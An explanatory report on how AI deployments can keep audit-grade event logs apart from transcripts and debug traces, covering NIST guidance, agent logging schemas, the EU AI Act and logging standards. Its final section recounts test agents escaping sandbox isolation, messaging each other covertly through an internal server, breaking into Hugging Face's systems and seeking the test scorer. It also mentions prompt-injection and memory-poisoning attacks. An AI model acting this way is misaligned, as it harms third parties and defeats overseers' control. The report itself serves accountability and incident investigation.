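# Separating audit-grade event logs from debug traces in frontier AI deployments: retention, tamper resistance and access

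## Event logs and traces in ordinary software

An event log records significant, predefined events in a computer system for the administrators who run the system and the auditors who check on it. A trace records a program's execution in detail, mainly for developers trying to find a fault. Most large programs can produce both, as can the systems through which companies offer frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time.

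After an accident or a complaint, an investigator or regulator may need to rely on a company's records without trusting the company. A record is fit for this use, or audit-grade, if its reader can see who or what caused each entry, detect later changes, check that no entries are missing, and count on the record lasting for a set period. Debug traces rarely meet that standard because nobody builds them to. AI developers could therefore keep audit-grade event logs apart from debug traces, with separate rules for storage and access. Whether that would help depends partly on how clear the distinction between logs and traces is, and in ordinary software it is less clear than the definitions suggest.

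The simplest log is a text file to which a program adds a line whenever something happens. In their *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kent and Souppaya (2006) note that logs were first used mainly for troubleshooting, and later to record what users did and investigate attacks. Audit logs thus grew out of developers' logs, which partly explains why the two still share so much infrastructure.

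### One failure, two records

Windows Installer is the part of Microsoft Windows that adds and removes programs. Suppose that it tries to install an imaginary photo editor, PhotoBox, on a disk with too little free space. Windows keeps a central event log for the operating system and its applications, and Microsoft's *Event Logging (Windows Installer)* lists the entries that the installer may add to it. The entry for this case is short:

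```
Event 11708   Product: PhotoBox -- Installation operation failed
```

An administrator in charge of a thousand machines can search their event logs for 11708 and get a list of failed installations without knowing how the installer works. Each event number is the number in the installer's error table plus 10,000, so a successful installation is 1707 in the table and 11707 in the event log.

The installer can also write a far longer file for troubleshooting. The lines below are invented for PhotoBox, in the format that appears in Microsoft's *Diagnosing Installation Errors* (2005) and Microsoft's *How to Interpret Windows Installer Logs*:

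```
MSI (s) (38:90) [09:14:07:120]: Doing action: LaunchConditions
Action ended 09:14:07: LaunchConditions. Return value 1.
MSI (s) (38:90) [09:14:09:377]: Doing action: InstallValidate
MSI (s) (38:90) [09:14:09:402]: Note: 1: 1601 2: D: 3: 81920 4: 20480
Action ended 09:14:09: InstallValidate. Return value 3.
```

The "(s)" marks a line from the process that does the installing, not the one that shows dialog boxes to the user. The pair 38:90 gives the last digits of the process and thread numbers, and the timestamp is precise to the millisecond. The first action succeeded, with return value 1. Error 1601 follows with three unlabeled values, whose meanings a developer has to look up: the disk, the kilobytes needed and the kilobytes free. Return value 3 means an unrecoverable error.

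The five lines shown here represent a file of thousands. The full file for one installation of a debugging package had more than 5,900 entries, and even the version Microsoft annotated for teaching, with most of the repetition removed, had around 1,000. The file exists only if someone turned on logging beforehand, and Microsoft's engineers disagree about how much to record. The 2005 article warns that the most detailed setting is not always helpful and makes the file larger, while the 2007 article recommends using it every time.

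The two records also overlap. The disk error can reach the event log too, as event 11601 under the add-10,000 rule. Event 1023, which records that an update failed to install, includes the location of the troubleshooting file, so a reader can use the event log to find the trace.

### The usual contrasts

| | Event log | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Administrators and auditors | Developers |
| Level of detail | Coarse: the installation failed | Fine: each action, its inputs and its return value |
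| Tolerance of noise | Low | High |
| Format | Often a shared standard | Whatever suits the developer |
| Event codes | Usually one for each type of event | Usually none |
| Stability of message types | Chosen early and changed with care | Change whenever the code does |
| Switching off and sampling | Normally on | Often off, or on for a sample |

Most of the table follows from its first row. An administrator usually has no access to the program's source code and may not read English, so Microsoft supplies translations of the installer's error messages. Developers reading a trace of their own program can work from a function name and a number. They also want fine detail, because the fault may lie in a step that nobody thought significant when designing the program.

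Noise means repeated or unhelpful entries. An administrator can easily miss one important line among many similar ones, so logging software often merges similar entries. Kent and Souppaya give the example of a network scan that produces a thousand entries, which software can replace with one entry and a count. High volume can also cause entries to be lost, because many logs have a maximum size, and a full log either overwrites its oldest entries or stops recording.

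A shared format matters because administrators compare entries from many programs. If one program writes dates as MMDDYYYY and another as MM-DD-YYYY, someone has to convert them before putting the events in order. The developer of a single program seldom has this problem.

Event codes serve a similar purpose. The number 11708 keeps its meaning when somebody rewords or translates the message, so software can count and filter by it. But a developer must define and document every event type, which is worthwhile for a failed installation and hardly so for a message that occurs at one point in the code and may vanish in the next version. Event types also change. Microsoft reworded event 1004 in version 2.0 of the installer and added other events later, but its documentation lists those changes, so a person comparing old and new logs can allow for them.

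The last row matters most for an investigation. Tracing slows a program down and fills disks, so developers often leave it off until something goes wrong, or keep only a sample, such as the trace of one request in a hundred. A sample that size is nearly as good as the full record for a fault that recurs all day, but if it is random, there is a 99 per cent chance that it contains no trace of a single harmful act. Even someone who makes a hundred separate harmful requests has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of leaving no trace. Event logs can have the same weakness. Kent and Souppaya include recording only one in every so many instances of an event among the settings that an organisation may choose, and they mention that an operating system might log an unauthorised access attempt only after three failed logins in a row.

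All of these criteria are matters of degree, and the same tools often serve both purposes. Syslog, a long-established scheme for sending log messages between machines, gives every message a severity number from 0 (emergency) to 7 (debug). An administrator can forward the severe messages to a central server and leave the debugging ones where they are, so that a chosen severity threshold separates the event log from the trace. This separation is reliable only if the severity numbers are, and Kent and Souppaya warn that some programs assign numbers unrelated to how serious an event is. Microsoft combined its event logging and tracing under a single model in Windows Vista. The vocabulary also varies, and in cloud software "trace" often refers more narrowly to the linked and timed steps of one request as it passes through several services. The people who keep a service running may consult such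 traces as often as its developers do.

### Audit logs

An audit log is a stricter kind of event log that mainly records who did what. In operating system logs, Kent and Souppaya separate system events, such as a service starting, from audit records, which cover logins, file access, changes to accounts and security policy, and the use of special privileges.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, sets requirements for keeping audit logs. Its discussion of what the records contain, in STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records*, lists event descriptions, time stamps, source and destination addresses, user or process identifiers, signs of success or failure, and the files involved. Other controls, in *Audit and Accountability* from FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, require an organisation to define in advance which types of event it logs and to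 review the records at an interval it has set. A control on non-repudiation calls for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed certain actions. FedRAMP's minimum list of those actions includes adding, changing, deleting, approving and sending data. An AI agent that sends e-mail for an employee fits that wording, though the control was presumably written with simpler software in mind.

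STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information* reproduces the catalogue's rule on protection, which is to guard both the records and the logging tools against unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when any of these occurs. Kent and Souppaya recommend that users whose actions create entries be able to add to the file but not rename or delete it and, if possible, not read it. They also advise organisations to consider having someone other than a system's administrator review its logs, since the logs include the administrator's own actions. Important entries should also go to a second machine. An intruder who edits the local log usually cannot reach the other copy, so comparing the two may reveal what the intruder wanted to hide. Where logging is critical, the program may have to shut down when it can no longer record. Clearing the log can itself leave evidence.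 The guide reproduces a Windows entry, event 517, which records that the audit log was cleared and names the account involved.

The guide is much less strict about debugging output. Kent and Souppaya advise that organisations generally need not store debugging messages that only the software's vendor can understand. Entries of some interest to the local administrator can stay on the local machine, and only those of particular interest should also go to the central servers. They also recommend leaving out sensitive data that nobody needs, because logs can accidentally capture passwords and the contents of e-mails. They acknowledge that some organisations keep nearly everything for a short time in case it proves useful, although this uses more resources and reduces usability. This advice is sensible for PhotoBox, but it assumes that debugging output has little value to anyone outside the firm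 that wrote the software.

The guide is now twenty years old, and its replacement is unlikely to settle such questions. The draft revision, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), covers only planning across an organisation and deliberately avoids recommendations on the details of log management. Scarfone and Souppaya ask reviewers whether the final version should include guidance on how long to store logs, and whether it should address new technologies such as generative AI. NIST's project page *Log Management* (2021), updated in November 2025, still lists the revision as a draft with public comments to address, so the technical advice of 2006 has no direct successor yet.

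### The records of one AI request

An AI deployment has some parts that ordinary software lacks. The central one is the model, a very large mathematical function, fitted to data, that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text piece by piece. A model alone can only produce output. An agent is a model set up to act over many steps. The software that runs the agent is called the harness. It passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the record of the run.

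Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an agent built on a model that an AI developer runs on its own servers. An accounts clerk asks the agent to find invoices more than 60 days overdue and send each customer a reminder. The harness joins this request to the system prompt, standing instructions that the wholesaler wrote beforehand (be polite, never threaten legal action), and sends both to the developer's servers. The model first produces a chain of thought, text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. It then produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a search of the accounts database.

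The model cannot run the search itself. The harness reads the tool call, checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and sends the result back to the model as further input. The cycle repeats, with a tool call for each e-mail, until the model produces a final answer for the clerk. The whole sequence of prompts, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs is the transcript. The run can leave all of the following records, though few deployments keep every one:

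| Step | Writer | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk signs in and makes the request | Wholesaler's application | Sign-in; user, session and time of the request |
| The run begins | Harness | Run number, model version, permitted tools; system prompt and prompt |
| The request reaches the AI developer | Developer's servers | Account, time, model, amount of text in and out, any error; possibly the text itself |
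| The developer screens the text for misuse | Developer's screening software | A score or a flag, and any decision to block |
| The model runs | Developer's servers | Timings, memory use, software faults |
| The model reasons and calls a tool | Harness, developer's servers, or both | Chain of thought, in full or in summary; the tool call |
| The harness searches the accounts | Harness and database | Permission check, search terms and result; the database's own entry for the query |
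| The reminders go out | Harness and mail server | Text of each e-mail; sender, recipients, subject and time |
| The run ends | Harness and developer's billing system | Final answer and status; the charge |

Many of these steps leave both metadata, such as the time, the account and the amount of text, and a payload, which is the content itself. The mail server's entry is metadata of a kind that administrators have kept for decades. If a reminder goes to a customer who paid last week, that entry is good evidence that the e-mail was sent. The explanation, perhaps that the model misread a payment date, is more likely to be in the transcript. The transcript is long, repetitive and free-form, and it has no event codes, so it looks like a trace by most of the usual criteria for distinguishing traces from logs.

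## Which records of an AI deployment belong in which class

### One e-mail, field by field

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an imaginary firm whose agent summarises the documents in a folder and e-mails some of them to people outside the firm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve any external e-mail with an attachment beforehand. On 6 March 2026 the agent sends an attachment to press@example.net, after a confirmation in its chat window from the account of a user named Alvarez.

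The table sorts the records of this run into audit-grade event logs and debug traces. The user, the tool call, the approval and the delivery come from Zhao's example, and the other rows list records that most agents of this kind produce.

| Field | In this run | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The user's account; the agent's name and version | Event log |
| Model version | The exact model that answered, and its settings | Event log |
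| Prompt | The user's request and the firm's system prompt | Unclear |
| Retrieved text | The documents that the agent read | Unclear |
| Reasoning | The chain of thought before the tool call | Unclear |
| Proposed action | A call to the e-mail tool, with recipient and attachment | Event log |
| Policy check | The rule, its version and the verdict | Event log |
| Approval | Who approved what, and when | Event log |
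| Executed action | The command that the harness actually ran | Event log |
| Effect | Delivery to press@example.net | Event log |
| Latency | How long each step took | Trace |
| Errors | Type of error; technical details and retries | Type in the event log, the rest in the trace |

Proposed and executed actions need separate entries because the harness can change or block a call before it runs. If it blocks an e-mail, the proposal may be the only sign that the agent tried to send one. Both entries also need to record the recipient and identify the attachment, for example with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), because the tool's name alone wouldn't distinguish a routine message from a leak to the press.

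The policy in Zhao's example requires a grant, a permission that a separate authorisation server issues for a particular recipient and attachment. The server has no grant for this e-mail, so the confirmation in the chat window does not satisfy the policy. If the firm used a single event type called "approved" for both grants and chat confirmations, its log could not distinguish them.

Latency is mostly useful to developers and belongs in the debug trace, but the times of events belong in the audit log. For another e-mail in the example, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, and compliance with the policy depends on that order. A duration can occasionally be evidence too. Someone who approves a forty-page attachment two seconds after it appears probably did not read it.

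The three unclear rows are free text and often confidential, but they may be the only records that explain the e-mail. Alvarez may have asked the agent to send the file to a newspaper, or one of the documents may have contained a hidden instruction to do so, an attack known as prompt injection. The other nine rows could be identical in both cases.

### Four published schemes

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, present a prototype that records every action of an agent as an event with eight fields:

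| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts (allow, deny or escalate) and the policy version |
| Human approval | The approver, the approval prompt that the person saw, and the time |
| Execution | The exact command or call that ran |
| Effects | The return value, change of state, outside response or error |
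| Context provenance | The sources that the agent retrieved, with their hashes; the earlier tool outputs it used; whether it was running in development, staging or production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program, its tool wrappers and its add-on packages |
| Delegation provenance | For work that another agent requested, which agent asked and with what authority |

"Intent" here means the proposed tool call, not the purpose behind it. The schema also has no field for the user's request or the system prompt, and no dedicated field for the model version. A hash of the agent's program would not change if an AI developer replaced the model behind a remote service.

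Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately left out the chain of thought because reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be something a provider's contract forbids customers to log. The variation is a good reason not to build event codes around reasoning, but a company can still store the text. E-mails and tool results also raise privacy concerns, and the recorder keeps those, encrypted if the operator chooses. The contractual concern and much of the intellectual property concern apply to a customer such as Zhao's firm. A frontier developer that runs its own model doesn't need permission to log the model's reasoning, so it has less reason than a customer to leave the reasoning out.

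The recorder stores the full content of the eight fields as a payload, separately from a short record that contains the time, the tool's name and a hash of the payload. For example, someone reading the short record can see that the agent sent an e-mail and when, but has to open the payload to see the recipient.

Named fields make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent runs and compared text searches of plain logs with queries on the fields. A text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them right, while the field query returned just the right one. A text search for a delegated action returned 13 matches, again with one right. The comparison somewhat favors the schema, because the same people planted the failures, wrote the queries and chose plain logging as the alternative. Even with all its protections,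 their recorder used only 512 bytes per event, so a million simulated actions would take up about half a gigabyte. The team also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in all, and found no approvals or delegations, so some fields will often be empty.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an audit trail that covers a longer period than the Flight Recorder in less detail. It begins with the training data and continues through fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), testing, release and operation. All events share a set of fields, including the time, the actor, the event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Human decisions have their own event types, with separate ones for approvals, waivers of a normal control and formal statements, such as one about licensing.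 The trail would therefore record who allowed an e-mail agent to go live under a particular rule, while the Flight Recorder would record when that rule was used to check an e-mail.

For individual requests, Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs under stricter access controls. In their hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could use the audit trail to identify which model version and prompt template were in use and who had approved them. The bank would still have to study other logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got that advice. The paper's sample code also records each request's latency, so even an audit trail may contain a field that by the usual criteria belongs in a debug trace.

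Engineers more often start from an existing tracing tool. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for traces and logs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define what to record about a call to a model. (A span is the timed record of one step.) The conventions require the type of operation, the provider and, if the call fails, an error type. They recommend recording the model that answered and the amount of text in and out. Nearly everything written by a person or model is opt-in, including system prompts, user messages, outputs, tool arguments and tool results. OpenTelemetry explains that this content is large and sensitive, and that companies may need different access rules for it.

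With these defaults, the record of the March e-mail would include the name of the e-mail tool but not the recipient. Zhao finds the same gap in a draft on agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient.

A company that wants the content can attach it to the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for uses such as testing. For production systems with sensitive data or high volumes, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference in the span. The conventions recommend running the upload step whether or not the span is sampled, so a company could keep one trace in a hundred and every transcript. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describe another opt-in method,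 an event that can store inputs and outputs independently of traces. The conventions are still in development, and the project plans to define a common way to write the references.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends three log streams in *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*: operational logs for investigating recent incidents and trends, compliance logs for audits and legal discovery, and debug logs for development. The streams differ mainly in purpose and retention, with debug logs kept for days and compliance logs for years. AWS also warns against logging only errors, which matters for agents because sending a harmful e-mail usually doesn't cause an error.

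AWS wants a "decision rationale" in the log entry for every agent operation, which is the opposite of the Flight Recorder's position on recording reasons. The same AWS guidance lists personal data in reasoning traces as a risk. It does not assign prompts or transcripts to a stream, and they could reasonably go in any of the three. Developers will want a transcript the next morning, investigators may need it in the first month, and lawyers may need it two years later.

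### What Article 12 requires

The EU's AI Act largely lets companies choose which fields to log. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping its provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

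The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, lists them as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The fields legislators specified therefore include some content as well as metadata.

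*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act and the Act's related rules on keeping logs prescribe no fields for tool calls, delegation or writes to an agent's memory. A company might therefore argue that metadata is enough. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Record-Keeping*, reads the first purpose of logging in Article 12 more broadly. It suggests a log that helps to identify the inputs behind unwanted behaviour, which is hard to do without storing those inputs.

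The duty will not apply for another year. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III | Biometrics, employment, education, migration, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
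| Systems embedded in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | Machinery, medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market can benefit from a grace period. The boundary of the high-risk category is still somewhat unsettled, because the European Commission's classification guidelines were only a draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss described them after the amendment.

Article 12 mostly does not apply to frontier developers, because it covers systems with a high-risk use, and a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is capable. If a software company uses a developer's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the software company is normally the provider and must supply the logging. It can log only what it sees, which may exclude the developer's misuse screening and the full chain of thought. A developer that sold such a tool under its own name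 would have the duty itself. Zhao's e-mail agent and most agents that developers use internally to write code or run experiments would probably not be high-risk.

The Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models separately. Pustozerova and colleagues describe one of those duties, reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which a code of practice covers in detail. They add that, according to the code, a company cannot reconstruct everything about an incident afterwards. That is a reason to keep good records, but it does not require a system to be able to produce them, as Article 12 does.

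### The logging standards

Two standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. Voting on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), closed in February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that the text had become a final draft, the last stage before publication, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it at that stage.

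The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is less advanced. It is part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* series from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026 and has a listed publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first Article 12 deadline. If the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company which follows it meets the corresponding requirements.

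Neither draft seems to have been written mainly for agents. CEN defines an event broadly, as a change in any state or set of circumstances, and includes expected changes that fail to happen. Its first examples are sensor readings, processor use and security status. According to VDE, the December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for error codes, retries, fallbacks, time stamps and component identifiers, and sets no fixed schema. Many of these items would go into a trace in ordinary software, so a company could not use the standard to separate its event log from its traces.

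The European draft also explains that traceability under Article 12 means an authority or the provider should be able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A version number would be enough to check the version for many systems, but checking the purpose often requires content. If the bank's chatbot may explain mortgages but not recommend one, only the text of its answers will show whether it followed that rule.

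### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

Defining event types in advance requires guessing which events will matter. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected views from 23 experts, argue that this is especially hard for agents. An agent combines tools, outside data and other agents while it runs, so the conditions that lead to an incident may never have existed during testing.

Designers can reduce the problem if they define events by where they happen. A mail gateway that logs every external message needs no separate event type for an agent leaking a file to a newspaper. The Flight Recorder works similarly, since its eight fields fit any tool call that passes through it, whatever the call is for. Companies can also revise their list of events as they learn, and the European draft standard has a clause on continual reassessment. But a new event type helps only with incidents that happen after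 the company adds it.

Recording at fixed points still misses some kinds of harm. The bank's chatbot did its damage with an answer and may not have called any tool. An attacker can plant an instruction in the memory an agent keeps between runs, to take effect weeks later, and a designer who thinks of actions as external tool calls may not log the write. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend recording memory reads and writes. A run can also do harm through a series of steps that each look normal, such as opening a salary file, summarising it and e-mailing the summary to an approved contractor.

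A transcript would help in all of these cases, provided that the harness included memory writes in it, because it records what passed between the user, the model and the tools even if nobody had named that kind of event in advance. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep transcripts alongside the event log, but a weak reason to give up event logs, which remain the practical way to find the one relevant run among millions.

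### One store with several views

If a company has to keep transcripts anyway, it could put everything in one detailed store and give each reader a filtered view. An auditor would see approvals and deliveries, and a developer would see timings and errors. Software would derive the events from the transcript, so the two could not conflict, and the company could create new views of old data to answer new questions. Ojewale and colleagues favour part of this approach. They want one log for checking integrity, comparing versions and preparing evidence, so that nobody has to build separate logging for each task.

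A single store for audit logs and debug traces tends to get a single set of rules. If the company keeps the store for as long as auditors need, it keeps years of private prompts. If it deletes the store early to protect privacy, it also loses the record of approvals. Developers need to change their trace formats freely, and any such change could break the auditors' view. An outside auditor who sees only a filtered view has to trust the company's filter, but giving the auditor the whole store would reveal far more than the audit requires.

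A company could keep audit logs and debug traces in one database and use software to enforce different rules for different fields. But it would effectively be building separate stores, with the added risk that one mistaken permission exposes all the records.

The published designs mostly collect data once and then store it in parts. The Flight Recorder separates its short records from the payloads, OpenTelemetry recommends references to external content, and Ojewale and colleagues use pointers to restricted logs. This keeps most of the benefit of a single store, as long as the links work. In Zhao's example, another e-mail has no correlation identifier, the shared number that links entries in different logs, and lists no grant. The authorisation server has also lost its log for that hour. A record still shows that the e-mail was sent, but nobody can establish whether it met the policy.

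### A class for transcripts

Storing content separately still leaves open which rules it should follow. If a company treats transcripts as part of the event log, it will keep a great deal of private text for years and open it to many readers. If it treats them as traces, it may sample them, delete them within days or never record them, although investigators have relied on transcripts in real incidents. A class of their own avoids both problems:

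| | Event log | Transcript | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Identities, versions, actions with their main arguments, checks, approvals, effects | Prompts, retrieved text, reasoning, full tool results, outputs | Timings, memory use, retries, technical details of faults |
| Normal reader | Administrators and auditors | Few people, for a stated reason | Developers |
| Format | Fixed fields | Free text with a fixed identifier | Whatever suits the developer |
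| Sampling | No | Not for agents that can do serious harm | Yes |
| Sensitivity | Moderate | High | Usually low |

The three streams that AWS recommends separate compliance logs from operational ones by purpose and lifetime, whereas this table separates transcripts from event logs by content. A company could use both divisions, for example by moving older event logs to cheaper storage.

Putting transcripts in a third class has drawbacks. Engineers have another boundary to maintain, and some tool calls will have to be split across it. In a call that sends an email, the recipient belongs in the event log because it determines what the action did, while the body belongs in the transcript. Developers debugging an agent will also want transcripts constantly, since a misread instruction is as much a fault as a crash. If they have to request access each time, they may start copying prompts into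 their debug traces, which the stricter rules don't cover.

Two classes of records are probably enough for a small firm with a harmless chatbot. Three are easiest to justify when an agent can send money, change software or access external systems, and the prompts are confidential. Most frontier developers' deployments meet both conditions.

If a developer gives its customers only a summary of the chain of thought, their records in the transcript class will not include the model's full reasoning for its actions. Only the developer can supply that reasoning, so a rule that made customers responsible for keeping transcripts would not preserve it.

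## What investigators of AI incidents have needed from the records

Rules for keeping event logs, transcripts and traces are useful only if they preserve what investigators need after an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, tried to work out those needs in advance because public incident databases relied on news reports and voluntary submissions and did not include activity logs. Their list can be compared with a large incident that happened within a year, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Outside researchers searched about 1,300 transcripts to find out how and why.

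### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from a pilot's mistake back to the airline's practices. For AI agents, they distinguish system causes, contextual causes and cognitive errors.

System causes come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and harness. Contextual causes are features of the particular task, such as vague instructions, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing a hidden command. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks or misunderstands something in its inputs, chooses badly or carries out its choice badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible faults in output and behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

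An incident can have causes of all three kinds. Suppose the agent in Zhao's example e-mailed the file to the press because it followed an instruction hidden in a document. The hidden instruction is a contextual cause, the harness's failure to filter it out is a system cause, and treating the document's text as a command is a cognitive error. Separating the causes helps because different people can fix them.

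Ezell and colleagues then list the records that could reveal each kind of cause. The table condenses their list and adds the class in which each record would normally belong:

| Record | Causes it can reveal | Class |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Transcript |
| User's prompt; outside information that the agent read | Contextual | Transcript |
| Logs of the harness's components | System | Event log or trace |
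| Reasoning | All three | Transcript |
| Outputs and actions | All three | Transcript, with the main actions also in the event log |
| Times, identifiers and other metadata | All three | Event log |
| System documentation, change logs and code | System | None: kept outside the run |
| Model version and settings | All three, mainly by rerunning the incident | Event log |
| Access to the model itself | All three, mainly by rerunning the incident | None: not a record |
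| Each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | Contextual | Mostly event log |

Reasoning, actions and metadata are the most broadly useful records of a run. They are split between transcripts and event logs, so an investigator with only one of the two would miss something important. Debug traces contribute little, apart from some of the harness's component logs.

The EchoLeak vulnerability was hard to explain without these records. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious e-mail containing hidden commands could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the problem. Public notices described what could happen, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had failed to recognise the commands as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the inputs and outputs,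 the model's reasoning, and the change logs for Copilot's defences.

Ezell and colleagues derived the list by argument, and their one case study used only public information. They warn that a chain of thought does not always reflect the process that produced the model's action, so even a complete transcript may give a misleading explanation of it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a particular vulnerability to obtain a secret string, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they found ways to communicate through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and then to reach the internet and Hugging Face, which runs a website where people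 share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI describes these events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026. The main dates are:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on Artifactory |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool reports network scanning; on-call staff let the test continue |
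| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed publicly |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
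| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the ExploitGym agents |
| 20 July | The two companies match stolen credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement |

OpenAI also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, on terms that let OpenAI set the scope and redact the report. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's account. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

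### The evidence for each finding

| Finding | Main evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were misusing OpenAI's research network | Security alerts on 27 June and 19 July; inspection of Artifactory on 5 July | Event log |
| OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | Credentials, a server name and a storage account known to both companies | Event log, and files that the agents left behind |
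| About 1,200 agents communicated, and about 700 joined the attack | Message board and transcripts | Transcript, and data that the agents left behind |
| Most agents that joined wanted to learn how the test was scored | Chain of thought | Transcript |
| Training had encouraged similar behaviour | Chain of thought from earlier training runs | Transcript |

The security alerts showed that something was wrong, but little more. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual calls to the services that manage identities and permissions, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

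The companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own intrusion. Its investigators had also found OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. The evidence was account and machine names, which belong in an event log. The companies had to compare their records to see the match, but they didn't need to read a chain of thought to establish whose agents were responsible.

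Most of what is known about the damage also seems to come from system records. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR relied on the two companies' timelines for some of these technical details. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's report, from 29 July, includes code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost entirely prose. Forlini also points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents. Prompts are among the first items on Ezell and colleagues' list. METR partly fills that gap, reporting that the instructions restricted each agent to one intended vulnerability.

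The best evidence of coordination came from directory names on an Artifactory server, which nobody had designed as a record. Agents wrote messages to each other in these names, and the messages stayed on the server. OpenAI gave METR a copy with about 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them pieces of encoded files. METR identified more than 70,000 separate messages and files, then used the transcripts to find out which agents had written and read them. One agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

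The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues has a field for delegation, but it would probably have missed these assignments because the harness did not arrange them. An agent received another agent's request as text in a tool call's result, so the request would have appeared in the transcript without producing a delegation event.

Transcripts were even more important for explaining motives. METR used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer (the software that would mark their work), and 89 expressed interest in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. About 60 agents were primarily motivated by learning about the scorer, and about 30 by finding solutions or transcripts.

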